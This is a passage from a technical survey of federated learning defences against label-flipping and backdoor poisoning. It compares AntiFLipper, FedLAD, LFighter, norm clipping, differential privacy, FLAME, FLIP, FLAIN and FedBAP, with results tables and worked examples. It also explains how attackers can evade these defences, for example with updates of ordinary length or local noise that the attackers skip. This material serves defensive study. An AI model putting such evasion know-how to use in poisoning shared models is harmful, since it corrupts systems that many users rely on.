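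2. In each round, the server compares client $j$'s accuracy, $a_j$, with the average, $\bar a$. It subtracts $0.1\,(\bar a - a_j)^2$ from the client's trust if the accuracy is below average, and adds the same expression if it isn't. It then rescales all the scores to add up to one.
3. From the third round on, it counts how often each client's trust is below 0.0005. After six such rounds, it excludes the client for good.
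4. It averages the remaining clients' models with trust as the weight.

The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds when 40% of clients swapped their labels in pairs, and the time the server took to aggregate one round on IID CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, Dirichlet | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.9% | 54.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51 ms |
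| Tolpegin and colleagues | 97.5% | 96.8% | 70.3% | 53.6% | 355 ms |
| LFighter | 97.5% | 96.8% | 70.0% | 64.6% | 468 ms |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1% | 96.8% | 70.1% | 68.2% | 48 ms |

AntiFLipper flagged every attacker and no honest client, by round 11 on MNIST and round 18 on CIFAR-10. It saves the server time partly by moving work to the clients, whose computation grows by about 11% if they test on all their data. LFighter did well in three of the four settings. It looks at only two of the ten output neurons, but attackers who swap every label affect all ten, so any two would expose them.

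AntiFLipper easily detects a client that swaps every label, because that client reports an accuracy near zero. A client with IID data that only relabels its dogs as cats can lose at most ten percentage points of accuracy, since a tenth of its pictures are dogs. If 40% of clients do this and lose the full ten points, each attacker is six points below the average and loses 0.00036 of trust per round. With 20 clients, trust starts at 0.05, so it would take almost 140 rounds to reach the threshold, ignoring the rescaling, and the CIFAR-10 experiments lasted 100 rounds. The attackers would lose weight during those rounds, but the server wouldn't exclude them.

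Rahman and colleagues also assume that protected software on each device measures and reports the accuracy, because a client that could report a false accuracy near the average would escape the penalty. They acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than defences usually make, and that an honest client with persistently unusual data could look like an attacker.

### FedLAD

*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) aims to work without a majority of honest clients. The server turns each client's whole model into a vector and stacks the vectors in a matrix. It then uses Gaussian elimination to select a linearly independent set, in which no model is an exact weighted sum of the others, and averages only those models. The reasoning is that a dependent model adds no new information and may come from one of several colluding attackers.

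FedLAD was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and AG_NEWS (news articles in four categories). There were ten clients with non-IID data, and 20 to 80% of them swapped two labels. Averaged over five runs, the attack success rate was lower with FedLAD than with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and two other defences. With FedLAD, the rate rose sharply only when attackers made up more than 50% of clients on CIFAR-10 and AG_NEWS, and more than 70% on CIFAR-100.

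Linear algebra seems unlikely to produce these results. Ten models trained on different data, each with about eleven million parameters, are almost certain to be linearly independent. For one to depend on the others, a weighted sum of the other nine would have to match all of its parameters exactly. Elimination would then almost certainly keep all ten models, and FedLAD would be a plain average. Rounding errors might make the server discard some models, but there is no obvious reason they would be the malicious ones.

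The argument that dependent models are redundant doesn't hold when the server averages models. Suppose two honest clients send identical models and one attacker sends a different one. Dropping the duplicate loses no algebraic information, but it raises the attacker's weight from a third to a half. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many models the server discarded or whose they were, so the results could have some other cause.

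### LFighter against backdoors

Jebreel and colleagues left backdoors to future work in 2022, and the papers on AntiFLipper and FedLAD report no backdoor tests. However, *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) tested LFighter against three backdoor attacks, as a baseline for a new defence. The attacks were model replacement, a distributed trigger, and Neurotoxin, which concentrates its changes on parameters that honest clients barely alter. The table shows backdoor success after 50 rounds on a small image network, with 40% of clients malicious.

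| Dataset and attack | IID, no defence | IID, LFighter | Non-IID, no defence | Non-IID, LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model replacement | 98.6% | 0% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, distributed trigger | 98.7% | 0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 10.2% | 0% | 83.6% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, model replacement | 97.3% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, distributed trigger | 97.6% | 0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
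| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 1.6% | 0% | 56.4% | 68.5% |

A defence designed only for label flipping stopped strong backdoors when the clients' data were similar. But on non-IID data it had no effect on four of the six attacks and was worse than having no defence against a fifth.

Neurotoxin hardly worked on IID data in the first place, so LFighter's zeros there mean little. A success rate of exactly zero on Fashion-MNIST is surprising. The target class was T-shirts, and Tolpegin and colleagues found that an unpoisoned model misclassified 118 of 1,000 shirts as T-shirts. Those errors alone would give a success rate of about 1.3% if the test images came from all the other classes, so the zeros may reflect how Molina-Coronado chose or counted the test images.

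The non-IID tests also had only 20 clients, compared with 100 in the IID tests, and the server picked 60% to 90% of the clients at random in each round. When it picks 12 of 20, attackers make up at least half of those picked about a quarter of the time, compared with about 1% of the time when it picks 60 of 100. Some of LFighter's failures could therefore come from rounds that happened to include too many attackers. But Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer saw a similar contrast between IID and non-IID data with FL-Defender on CIFAR-10, where all 20 clients took part in both cases, so differences in the clients' data probably explain at least part of the contrast.

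When LFighter succeeded, it may have detected only the size of the update. Model replacement enlarges the update, and k-means easily separates long vectors from short ones, whatever caused the difference. Nobody appears to have published a test of LFighter against a backdoor that comes from poisoned data alone, or against one in a network as large as ResNet18, so its performance in those cases can only be inferred from its steps.

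### Following a backdoor through the steps

LFighter may look at the wrong neurons. Under label flipping, honest and malicious clients disagree about the same dogs, so all of them have large gradients at the dog and cat neurons. Under a backdoor, only the attackers' gradients grow. Suppose the cat and dog neurons, which are hard to tell apart, have an average gradient length of 1 in every client, and the car and plane neurons have 0.5. Four of 20 clients train a car-to-plane backdoor that triples their gradients at those two neurons. The totals are 20 each for cat and dog, but only 16 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 14 each for car and plane. The server would compare the clients at the cat and dog neurons, where this backdoor leaves little trace. (The dog-to-cat test on CIFAR-10 avoided this problem, because the attack was on two classes that the model confuses anyway.)

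Triggered images from many classes make the trace more lopsided. If a client adds the trigger to 20% of its images, drawn evenly from the nine other classes, and labels them "plane", its average error falls by 0.2 at the plane neuron but rises by only about 0.02 at each of the other nine. The plane neuron may stand out, but no second neuron does. The defence may still work, since the server could identify the attackers from the plane neuron alone. Molina-Coronado's description of the attacks doesn't specify a source class, and LFighter still stopped them on IID data.

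How well the clustering step works depends on how much honest clients differ from each other. In the earlier dog example, the backdoored client started out 41 degrees from an honest one, compared with 154 degrees for the label flipper. K-means could separate clients 41 degrees apart if the honest clients were within a few degrees of each other. With non-IID data, the largest difference between clients may be how much dog data they have. Suppose k-means puts eight honest clients in one cluster and the remaining eight in another with the four attackers. If both clusters are equally spread out, the server drops the smaller, honest one, and the attackers' share rises from 20% to a third.

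*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) also reports that label flipping changes a model's behaviour on honest clients' ordinary data more obviously than a backdoor does. But its detector, which compares what different models compute internally, worked well against both. On non-IID data, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for label flipping and 1 for two kinds of backdoor, on a measure that combines missed attackers and false alarms. The faint trace that backdoors leave in the output layer therefore makes them harder to find there, but other methods can still detect them.

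Label flippers stay visible even after the server accepts a malicious update, because their updates keep conflicting with those from honest clients. But each backdoor update the server accepts helps the model learn the trigger, which makes the next one more likely to be missed. In the example, the angle ends up at 4 degrees, which k-means would be unlikely to separate from ordinary variation.

If the server instead rejects the attackers from the start, the model never learns the trigger and the attackers stay at 41 degrees. LFighter should therefore tend to stop a backdoor completely or hardly at all. Molina-Coronado's tests are consistent with this, since the attack success rate was either zero or above 98% in eleven of LFighter's twelve results, although most of the undefended attacks also succeeded almost completely.

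The method of Tolpegin and colleagues might identify the attackers later, because it keeps their early updates on the plot. Late discovery still helps against label flipping, since the model recovers once the server excludes the attackers, but a backdoor can stay in the model for hundreds of rounds after they leave. AntiFLipper would have the same timing problem. A client that tests the shared model on its triggered images reports low accuracy only until the model learns the trigger, and after that the server has no reason to reduce its trust in the client.

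## Defences that clip updates and add noise

With norm clipping, the server limits how far any client can move the model, and it may then add random noise to mask any remaining influence. The server treats all clients alike, so it doesn't need to work out which ones are malicious, and the defence can work even when malicious updates look just like honest ones. How well it works depends mostly on the length of the malicious updates and the number of attackers.

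### How clipping limits one client

The server sets a bound $B$, scales any longer update down to that length and leaves shorter ones alone. With $m$ equally weighted clients, the next shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / B)}$$

Clipping changes an update's length but not its direction.

In an example with ten clients, nine send honest updates of length 1, and one, which is planting a backdoor, enlarges its update to length 10. Without clipping, the enlarged update adds 1.0 to the average, more than the 0.9 that the nine honest updates could add if they all pointed in the same direction. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 1 reduces the backdoor client's contribution to 0.1.

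Three label flippers in place of that client would train normally and send updates of length 1. If their updates point the same way, together they add 0.3 to the average. Clipping doesn't change this because none of the three updates exceeds the bound.

Clipping also leaves the backdoor attacker with some influence. If he takes part in ten rounds, his shifts of 0.1 can add up to the 1.0 he previously achieved in one round, though honest clients' training may undo some of this between his turns.

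### From noise to differential privacy

After clipping, the server can add random noise to every parameter of the average. With enough noise, training becomes differentially private, meaning that the finished model reveals little about any one participant's data. Formally, an algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one element and any set $R$ of possible results,

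$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_2) \in R] + \delta$$

To see how this acts as a defence, suppose $D_1$ includes the attacker's data and $D_2$ leaves it out. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, training produces much the same model on either dataset, so the attacker's data has little effect.

The noise can only mask a change of limited size, which is why the server clips first. If one client can move the average by at most $s$, Gaussian noise with the following standard deviation is enough for one round when $\varepsilon$ is at most 1:

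$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\varepsilon} \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

In the ten-client example, $s$ is 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 0.48, which easily hides the attacker's push of 0.1. But the noise also affects honest clients' work. Across eleven million parameters, it has a length of about 1,600, while the average update has a length of at most 1. If 10,000 clients took part in the round, each could move the average only a thousandth as far, and the noise would have a length of about 1.6. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy much more in small federations than in large ones.

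An attacker who pushes in the same direction every round can also overcome the noise. After $T$ rounds, the pushes add up to $0.1T$, while the noise in that direction typically reaches only $0.48\sqrt{T}$ because much of it cancels. The two are equal after about 23 rounds, ignoring the effects of honest training. The privacy guarantee also weakens with each round, because in the simplest accounting the $\varepsilon$ values add up.

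In central differential privacy, the server adds noise to the combined update. The guarantee covers a whole client, but clients have to trust the server with their individual updates. In local differential privacy, each client clips the gradient of every training example and adds noise before sending its update. This usually protects single examples rather than the whole client, and it relies on clients to follow the procedure.

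The formal guarantee is often too weak to explain how well these methods work. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 for the whole of training, the guarantee allows one attacker to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^\varepsilon$, or about 20. A 5% chance that the finished model misclassifies a marked image as the attacker wants could therefore rise to 100% when the attacker takes part. For three attackers working together, the factor is $e^9$, or about 8,100. This makes the guarantee especially weak against label flipping, which usually needs several clients to do much damage.

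### The first tests of clipping

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their model-replacement attack against clipping and noise. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Tight clipping and heavy noise could stop it, but they greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise because it makes a large change to the model.

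Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, were more optimistic. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. In the main tests of clipping, one attacker took part in every round. The attacker tried to make the model read sevens written by certain people as ones, and multiplied his update by about 30 so that averaging would not cancel it out. Unlike most earlier researchers, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted images.

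The attacker knew the bound on update length and trained his model so that the enlarged update would just fit within it. With a bound of 3, his model could be a distance of only 0.1 from the shared model before he enlarged the update. At least 90% of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds, so the bound hardly affected them. The bound stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task.

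Clipping updates to a bound of 5 did not stop the attack alone, but adding a little Gaussian noise made the attack much less successful. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to stop the attack rather than to protect data. They had no general method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise.

Attacks also did worse when attackers made up less than 1% of clients, or when the attackers targeted sevens from more writers. Targeting more writers makes the false rule harder to fit without damaging the rest of the model, and it means honest clients have more correct examples to train on.

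Clipping requires the server to know each update's length but not its contents. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the bound, which would make clipping compatible with secure aggregation. In 2019, researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

Sun and colleagues also left open whether an attacker could do better by planning over many rounds. A year later, Wang and colleagues introduced the attack that uses pictures of Southwest planes, in a paper subtitled *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* in reply to the title of Sun and colleagues' paper.

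### Differential privacy against one attacker

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared plain clipping with both kinds of differential privacy. They divided the EMNIST handwritten digits among 2,400 participants with 100 images each. In each of 300 rounds, the server picked 24 participants, one of whom was always an attacker. The attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of each of his images white, labelled them all "0" and used model replacement. The table gives averages over five runs.

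| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, bound 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping, bound 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping, bound 5, with a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central differential privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central differential privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

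Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends against backdoors better than earlier methods. In their summary, they compare its backdoor success rates of 10% and 6% with the 37% from clipping at a bound of 5. But clipping at a bound of 3 reduced the rate to 7% while keeping accuracy at about 90%. Central differential privacy reduced the rate by one more point but lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

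Even that one-point advantage may not be real, because some of the remaining "backdoor accuracy" may be ordinary error. A model with 78% accuracy misreads 22% of digits, and if its errors were spread evenly, it would misread about 2% of the images as "0" without any attack. For the local version, at 62% accuracy, the figure would be about 4%.

Privacy is the better reason to use differential privacy here. Naseri and colleagues also ran attacks on a different dataset that tried to identify which images were in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One attack was right 75% of the time with no defence and 74% with clipping alone, but only 52% with central differential privacy.

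Word prediction was harder to protect. With 51,548 Reddit users as clients, the attacker taught the model to complete three sentences about London with words of the attacker's choice. The attack worked about 80% of the time. Clipping lowered this to between 60% and 70%, and central differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 lowered it to between 39% and 50%. Accuracy on Reddit fell from about 19% to 16%, a loss of roughly a sixth of the model's correct predictions, though Naseri and colleagues describe the loss as very small.

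Clipping also became less effective as the number of attackers grew. In a second experiment, 100 clients held the EMNIST digits and all trained in every round. With 50 attackers and a clipping bound of 5, the backdoor succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 98% with no defence. On CIFAR-10, where the attackers labelled red cars as cats, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 85% with no defence. This many attackers don't need long updates, much like the three label flippers in the ten-client example.

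### When only honest clients add noise

Local differential privacy can make a backdoor stronger. Attackers control their own devices, so they can skip the required clipping and noise. Naseri and colleagues found that backdoor accuracy was then higher than with no defence. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, main-task accuracy fell from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST and from about 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10.

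Naseri and colleagues explain that differential privacy restricts which models an honest client can reach in training, but does not restrict the attacker. In the ten-client example, if clipping and noise halve the useful part of each honest update, the nine honest clients contribute 0.45 to the average instead of 0.9. The attacker still contributes 0.1, so his share rises from 10% to 18%.

Label flipping should benefit in the same way, and perhaps more, because honest clients' training on correctly labelled dogs normally holds it back, but Naseri and colleagues tested only backdoors. Central differential privacy avoids the problem as long as the server clips the updates and adds the noise itself.

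### Backdoors with updates of ordinary length

Clipping works well against model replacement. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of a scaled single-round attack from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwriting data, and it had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. It was far less effective against attackers who made up 10% of clients, trained on triggered images and sent unscaled updates over 300 rounds. The table shows the average success rate over the last 30 of those rounds.

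| Trigger | CIFAR-10, FedAvg | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, FedAvg | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Distributed pattern | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Edge-case images | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Optimised (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Optimised (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping lowered the success rate by more than ten points for only one attack, the distributed trigger on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, most of the success rates were slightly higher with clipping than without it. Clipping did shorten the life of one backdoor, the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, which stayed above 50% success for 127 rounds after the attackers left, compared with 263 under FedAvg.

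These attackers didn't send unusually long updates for the server to clip. Each had only a small influence in any one round, but they took part repeatedly throughout the attack. A tighter clipping bound would shorten honest updates too, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce the attackers' relative influence.

### FLAME

The three parts of FLAME are meant to cover one another's gaps. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, reason that a backdoored update can differ from honest ones in direction, in length or hardly at all. Their defence uses clustering for the first kind, clipping for the second and noise for the third. Each round has the following steps:

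1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients, $c_{ij} = 1 - \cos\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them.
2. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that LFighter uses when each client holds one class. A cluster must contain more than half the clients, so there can be only one, and the server drops every client outside it.
3. It measures how far each client's model has moved from the shared one and takes the median of these lengths as the clipping bound, $S_t$. Dropped clients count towards the median, so it stays within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest.
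4. It clips the remaining updates to $S_t$ and averages them with equal weights, because a client could lie about how much data it has.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$ to every parameter, where $\lambda$ depends on the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

Honest updates get shorter as training converges, so a fixed clipping bound that suits the early rounds would later let an attacker send overly long updates. A bound set to the median update length shrinks with them. However, about half of all updates are longer than the median, so the server clips some honest clients in most rounds.

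Nguyen and colleagues tested the steps on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Each table cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy.

| Noise, σ | Noise only | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

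Noise alone stopped the backdoor only at a level that nearly halved accuracy. After clustering and clipping, a tenth as much noise stopped it without reducing accuracy.

In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, to leave no clear gap between malicious and honest updates. With clustering alone, the backdoor's success rate reached 100%. The full defence reduced it to zero, even though the clustering step caught very few attackers.

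The theory is weaker than these results. Nguyen and colleagues treat a differentially private model as free of backdoors, but differential privacy only limits how much an attacker can raise the probability of a backdoor. They also prove their result about direction and length only for linear models, and rely on experiments for deep networks.

FLAME did much worse in later tests. Dao and colleagues found that, against the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, it caught only 11.5% of malicious updates, and the backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% under FedAvg. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME dropped were malicious, a smaller share than it would have got by dropping clients at random, since about 15% of the clients in those rounds were malicious.

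The way the data were split among clients probably explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues gave each client a random set of CIFAR-10 images in their main comparison, whereas Dao and colleagues used a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5. Under a Dirichlet split, honest clients with unusual classes may look more suspicious than a backdoor attacker whose data are otherwise ordinary. Nguyen and colleagues also found that clustering missed the attackers on very non-IID data, but the backdoor still failed in their tests. On FEMNIST, where Dao and colleagues used a much smaller network, FLAME caught 69.4% of the malicious updates.

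### Clipping and noise against label flipping

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer write that methods based on differential privacy consider only backdoors and "are not designed to counter label-flipping attacks". They are describing the methods' purpose, and they don't measure how the methods perform against label flipping. Two of the experiments above come close to measuring this, because their authors use the word "backdoor" more broadly.

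The attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiments added no trigger to the images. He labelled certain people's handwritten sevens as ones, which is a limited form of label flipping. Clipping stopped him because he was one client in 30 and depended on enlarging his update. If ten of the 30 clients had mislabelled their sevens and sent updates of ordinary length, a clipping bound of 3 would have left most of those updates unchanged.

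Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise, against 90 image "backdoors" that each turn a whole class into another, which is the goal of targeted label flipping. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, so this would cover every possible source and target. They report that FLAME stopped every attack and preserved accuracy. This is evidence that the three steps together can stop flipped classes, but it doesn't show which step was responsible, or that clipping and noise would be enough without clustering.

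Clustering is the step in FLAME most likely to catch attackers who only flip labels, since it's the only one that uses the direction of updates. But flipped labels barely change the direction of a large network's update, so clustering would have the same difficulty as other defences that compare whole models. FLAME should therefore be more reliable against label flipping in small networks with similar clients.

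Clipping could in principle also help against label flipping, if the server measured length at the neurons for the affected classes. When 20% of dogs carry the label "cat" and FedAvg stalls, the malicious error at the dog and cat neurons is four times as long as the honest one. If the server clipped both to the honest length, the honest clients' combined influence would be four times the attackers', and the model would start moving towards the correct labels again.

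This difference disappears when measured over the whole network. The honest and flipped ResNet18 updates that Jebreel and colleagues compared were almost equally long, so no bound on total length could shorten the flipped update without also shortening the honest one. Clipping only the updates to the two affected neurons to the honest length would remove almost two thirds of the flipped update at those neurons. The server would first have to find the neurons, as LFighter does, and with non-IID data it would also clip updates from honest clients that happen to hold many dog images.

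## Defences that search for triggers

A working backdoor must be present in the shared model, even if the updates that planted it looked ordinary. FLIP, FLAIN and FedBAP therefore try to weaken the link between a trigger and its target class in the model itself. None of them requires the server to inspect individual updates, so all three should be compatible with secure aggregation.

### FLIP: reconstructing the trigger

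If a small white square makes a model classify any picture as a plane, then a search for the smallest change with that effect should find something like the square. FLIP has honest clients run this search. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and controls how much of the pattern shows through. Adding the trigger to a picture $x$ gives

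$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta$$

For a target class $t$, the client looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x', t) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered picture to the target class. The second adds up the mask's values, so it favours triggers that change few pixels. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. An unpoisoned model might need changes to 80 pixels before it classifies a car as a plane, while a model that has learned a three-by-three square as a trigger needs only nine. *FLIP* calls the size of the smallest mask the distance between two classes.

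A selected client and the server then take these steps:

1. The client estimates the distances between classes and picks the pairs that are furthest apart, where training has the most room to make the model more robust. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, so the client first runs one rough search per target class and uses the results to rank the pairs.
2. For each chosen pair, it reconstructs a trigger. If it has more than five pictures of both classes, it searches in both directions. Otherwise it only searches from the class it has.
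3. It adds the triggers to its own pictures, keeps the correct labels, and trains on these pictures along with the ordinary ones.
4. The server averages the clients' models as usual.
5. Once the model is in use, it refuses to answer when its highest probability is below a threshold, which was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

The clients need only their own labelled data, and the server needs none. Step 3 gives honest clients the examples they lacked, which are pictures of cars with something like a white square, labelled "car". Their updates then counteract the backdoor directly.

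The main test used 100 clients with non-IID data. Ten trained in each round, four of them malicious, and the attack continued in every round after the model had converged. The table shows backdoor success, including for versions of FLIP with one part removed.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Krum | 0.1% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| FLIP | 1.9% | 17.7% | 22.9% |
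| FLIP, never refusing to answer | 22.4% | 30.7% | 52.5% |
| FLIP, no training on triggers | 51.8% | 98.5% | 83.1% |

On CIFAR-10, almost half of the improvement came from withholding predictions, which protects users from the attacker's chosen label but doesn't give them the correct one. Withholding predictions also reduced clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.3%.

The paper states that all the existing defences failed in this test, but Krum didn't. Krum's weakness was its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which fell to 40.3%. On MNIST, it was slightly better than FLIP on both measures.

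FLIP depends on reconstructing the trigger fairly well. In a test of single-round attacks on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was about 80% with no defence. Training on patches of random shapes left the rate at 81% to 82%, while training on FLIP's reconstructed triggers reduced it to 7.8% and training on the attacker's real trigger reduced it to 2.6%. The paper also proves that training on a reconstructed trigger can't help the backdoor if the reconstruction is close enough to the real trigger. The proof covers a one-layer classifier with one honest and one malicious client. Honest clients can't check whether their reconstruction is close enough, because they don't know the real trigger.

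### FLAIN: reversing the quiet neurons

The server can't search for neurons that respond to a trigger it doesn't have, but it can look for neurons that barely respond to ordinary pictures. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, use this approach to edit the model once, after training has finished:

1. Before training starts, the server saves the initial weights of the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. When training ends, it subtracts them from the final weights to find how far each one moved.
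2. It runs a small set of clean, labelled pictures through the model and averages the activation that each neuron passes to this layer.
3. For each neuron $i$ whose average activation $x_i$ is at or below a threshold $\theta$, it reverses the change in the outgoing weights:

$$w_i^* = \begin{cases} w_{0,i} - \Delta w_i & \text{if } x_i \le \theta \\ w_{0,i} + \Delta w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

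4. It measures accuracy on the clean pictures. If accuracy has fallen by less than a set tolerance, at most 3.5 points in the experiments, it raises the threshold slightly and repeats step 3 with more neurons.
5. When the loss reaches the tolerance, it stops and rescales the layer's weights to their original overall length.

An older method, pruning, sets the weights of quiet neurons to zero. For example, a neuron that detects the square might start training with a weight of 0.1 towards "plane" and end with 0.9. FLAIN subtracts the increase of 0.8 from the starting weight, which gives 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. If the square gives this neuron an activation of 5, the neuron adds 4.5 to the plane score in the backdoored model, nothing after pruning, and −3.5 after FLAIN. In a real network, there are usually other layers between this one and the scores, but the principle is the same. If the square also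 adds 2 to the plane score through neurons that ordinary pictures use, its total effect on the score is 2 after pruning and −1.5 after FLAIN.

FLAIN suppressed the backdoor far better than pruning did on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues tested three target classes with ten clients, four of them malicious, using non-IID data and a distributed trigger. The backdoor succeeded 92% to 97% of the time under FedAvg, 79% to 92% after pruning, and less than 2% after FLAIN. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 to 4.8 points. The server used 60 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the easier datasets.

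Ding and colleagues tested only fixed pixel patterns, either whole or split among clients. An optimised trigger would probably be harder for FLAIN to remove, because the trigger relies on features the model has already learned for the target class. The neurons for those features also respond to clean pictures, so their activation wouldn't be low.

### FedBAP: training on a stronger pattern in the same place

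FedBAP also searches for a trigger, but it keeps only the location. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, reason that a backdoored model relies too heavily on one small region of the picture. They train it to give the right answer whatever that region contains. The defence starts once the model has partly converged, which was round 100 of 200 in their main experiments:

1. Each client searches for a mask and pattern for every possible target class, using the same objective as FLIP. It keeps the smallest mask that changes the model's answer at least 90% of the time.
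2. The server averages the clients' masks and rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, which gives one shared location.
3. Each client designs a new pattern for that location. It minimises the cosine similarity between the activations that reach the output layer with the pattern and without it, so the pattern disrupts the model's view of the picture as much as possible.
4. In every later round, the client adds its pattern to its own pictures, keeps the correct labels, and trains on them before its normal training. It multiplies the loss on these pictures by a scaling factor, $c_t$:

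$$c_t\, \mathcal{L}(x', y)$$

5. Clients report this loss to the server, which adjusts $c_t$ for the next round. The loss shrinks as the model gets used to the patterns, so the server raises the factor to maintain the pressure.

Yan and colleagues call these patterns benign adversarial perturbations. They are adversarial because they are designed to confuse a model, and benign because honest clients use them to make the model more robust. Like FLIP, FedBAP needs only the clients' own labelled data.

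Some parts of FedBAP mattered more than others. In a test on CIFAR-10, the full method reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 97.9% to 1.6%. With a random pattern in the right place, the rate was 2.3%. But when the server didn't adjust the scaling factor, the defence had almost no effect, and the rate was 97.3%. Yan and colleagues write that removing any part significantly weakened the defence, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of the random pattern.

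FedBAP also raised clean accuracy in that test, from 85.8% to 90.0%. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to the model learning more robust features. Another likely reason is that their clients made ten passes over their data in each round on top of the usual two.

### What these defences would do about flipped labels

The papers on FLIP, FLAIN and FedBAP report no tests of label flipping. Their steps suggest that they would do little to stop it.

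FLIP would search for the smallest pattern that turns a dog into a cat. If the model already classifies the dog as a cat, no pattern is needed, so the mask is empty, both terms of the objective are close to zero, and the altered picture is the same as the original. Honest clients already train on that picture with the label "dog". FLIP might also skip this pair, because it prioritises classes that are far apart, and the attack has moved dogs closer to cats.

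Refusing to answer when the model's confidence is low wouldn't help much either. In the earlier calculation, where the model splits its probability between dog and cat, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, which is above FLIP's thresholds.

FedBAP searches for a pattern that turns pictures of every class into the target class. Flipping dog labels to cat changes the model's answers for only one class in ten, so the search would find much the same pattern as in an unpoisoned model. Clients would then train on pictures with a patch unrelated to the attack.

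Both defences give honest clients extra training on correctly labelled dogs, but this doesn't reduce the share of dogs labelled "cat". An attacker who only changes his data still follows the server's training instructions, so he adds the same kind of patch to his dogs and trains the model to call them cats. His extra training grows along with everyone else's.

FLAIN would target the wrong neurons in a label-flipping attack. The model recognises a dog using neurons that respond to features such as fur and ears, and those neurons also respond to the dogs in the server's clean pictures. Label flipping changes which label the model assigns based on these features, so it doesn't need neurons that barely respond to ordinary pictures.

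The server could use its clean pictures to detect the attack more directly. At the accuracies in the earlier dog-to-cat test on FedAvg, the attack would reduce the number of correct answers on 60 clean dog pictures from about 38 to 26. A server could notice that drop if it knew what to expect from an unpoisoned model. But FLAIN uses the pictures only to find low-activation neurons and to check overall accuracy.

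### FedBAP's comparison with its rivals

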